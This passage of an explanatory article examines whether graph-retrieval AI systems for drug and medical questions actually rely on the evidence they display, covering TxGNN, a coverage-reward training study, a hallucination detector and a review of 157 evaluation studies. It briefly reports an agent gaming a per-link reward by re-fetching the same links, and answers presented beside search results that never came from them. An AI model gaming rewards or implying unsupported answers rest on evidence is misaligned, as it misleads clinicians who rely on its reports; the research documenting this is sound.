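In another example, TxGNN's top suggestion for Kleefstra syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that delays speech and development, was the sleeping pill zolpidem. The path runs through GABRG2, a gene for part of the receptor zolpidem acts on. Huang and colleagues note that a sedative at first seemed a poor choice for an underdeveloped brain, but they cite anecdotal reports and some clinical studies in which zolpidem temporarily increased the activity of underactive nerve cells. The path would be the same whether zolpidem helped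 or harmed, so the support for the suggestion comes from those reports and studies.

A pharmacist who can judge a knowledge-graph path can use it as an argument for that one answer, even if the model didn't use the path to produce it. But to decide how far to trust the model on the next pair of drugs, the pharmacist needs to know whether its answers depend on the evidence.

### Training a model to find supporting evidence

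In *Clearing the FoG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study the gap between correct and supported answers from agents, which are language models that query a graph over several steps. They use general-knowledge questions, not medical ones. An answer is "reached" if it appears anywhere in what the graph returned. It is "supported" if the retrieved links alone are enough to derive it. A program checks this by running the question's formal query on those links.

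An earlier agent called PoG, which uses GPT-4o mini, answered 39.3% of the questions in one test set correctly. The correct answer appeared in its search results for only 35.7%. Even if it got every one of those right, the share of its correct answers that never appeared in the results would be at least

(39.33 − 35.70) / 39.33 = 9.2%

The model must have produced these answers from memory or by guessing. A user who saw the search results beside such an answer could easily assume that the answer came from them.

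Most training methods reward an agent for the right answer and not for finding the evidence. Sun and colleagues add a reward based on

coverage = supporting links retrieved / all supporting links

With this reward, coverage on the same test set rose from 51.4% to 58.6%, and accuracy rose from 47.0% to 50.5%. When the agent earned credit each time it retrieved a supporting link, it fetched the same links again in 29.4% of its queries. Giving credit only for the first retrieval reduced this to 8.6%.

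The method would be hard to apply to drug interactions. For a question such as who directed a film, the right links determine the answer, but no formal query turns "both drugs bind CYP2C9" into "major". A program therefore can't decide which links support a severity grade, and pharmacologists would have to label them. The trained agent also missed about 41% of the supporting links, and coverage measures which links it retrieved, not whether it used them.

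### Wrong answers with the right path in the prompt

A model can fail to use a path even when the path contains the answer. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B, an older small model, 5,000 questions about films. Each question needed only one link, such as the one between a film and its release year, and the prompt always included that link among up to 20 facts.

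Li and colleagues measured two things inside the model. One was how much of its attention went to the path with the answer and how much went elsewhere. The other was how closely its internal representation of the answer matched the retrieved facts. They split the answers at the median of each measure and counted the hallucinations, which here means answers that did not sufficiently match the correct one:

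| | Close match to the facts | Weaker match |
|---|---|---|
| More attention on the path | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Less attention on the path | 5.0% | 22.2% |

Even in the best group, one answer in 20 was wrong. Among answers with a close match, hallucinations were more common when attention was more concentrated on the right path. But the differences in attention were small. By the paper's formula, the average share on the path was about 88% in the upper row and 85% in the lower.

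Li and colleagues also built a hallucination detector, but it would not yet help a pharmacist. Its AUC for Llama was 0.66 with the two internal measures alone and reached 0.83 only with surface features such as the answer's length and number of commas. Both measures also require the path from the question to the correct answer, which nobody has when the answer is unknown.

Removing evidence is a more direct test. In ColdDDI, masking enzymes and targets showed that a fine-tuned model used them for some interactions. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on TxGNN and scored it from 0 to 1 with AUPRC, which combines precision and recall over all possible cut-offs:

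| Links that TxGNN could use | Share of the graph | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.890 |
| Only those the Explainer scored above 0.5 | 14.9% | 0.886 |
| Only those it scored below 0.5 | 85.1% | 0.628 |

This is good evidence that the Explainer finds links that TxGNN depends on. The evidence applies to the links as a group, so it doesn't prove that any one displayed path decided a particular prediction. K-Paths has no equivalent step. It chooses its paths before the model answers, and nothing in the method ensures that the answer depends on them.

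### How often researchers test safety and clinical use

Tests of this kind are uncommon in medicine. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of medical systems that use retrieval, published or posted between January 2024 and May 2026. Of these studies, 27 used a graph to retrieve or organize the evidence.

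| What the researchers evaluated or how they tested | Studies |
|---|---|
| Safety, as a formal outcome | 45 of 157 |
| Use in a realistic workflow, or later testing | 17 of 157 |
| A prospective clinical study | 2 of 157 |
| Use in real care, or monitoring after launch | 3 of 157 |
| Whether the evidence supported the answer | 41 of 157 |
| Whether cited sources were real and supported the answer | 12 of 157 |
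| How the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 |

The categories overlap, and the review counts what researchers reported without grading the quality of their work. "Safety" also covers quite different measures. In 22 of the 45 safety evaluations, the main measure was a general rating of safety, harm or risk. Only 10 mainly used specific clinical outcomes, such as medication errors, missed contraindications and failures to recognize an urgent case. Zhao and colleagues did not count accuracy alone as a safety measure, because an accurate answer can still omit a warning the patient needs.

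Experts or other people rated the outputs in 94 studies, but only 26 reported how well the raters agreed. Researchers scored the final output of all 27 graph systems, checked the retrieved paths or other intermediate results in 11, and checked the quality of the graph in 6.
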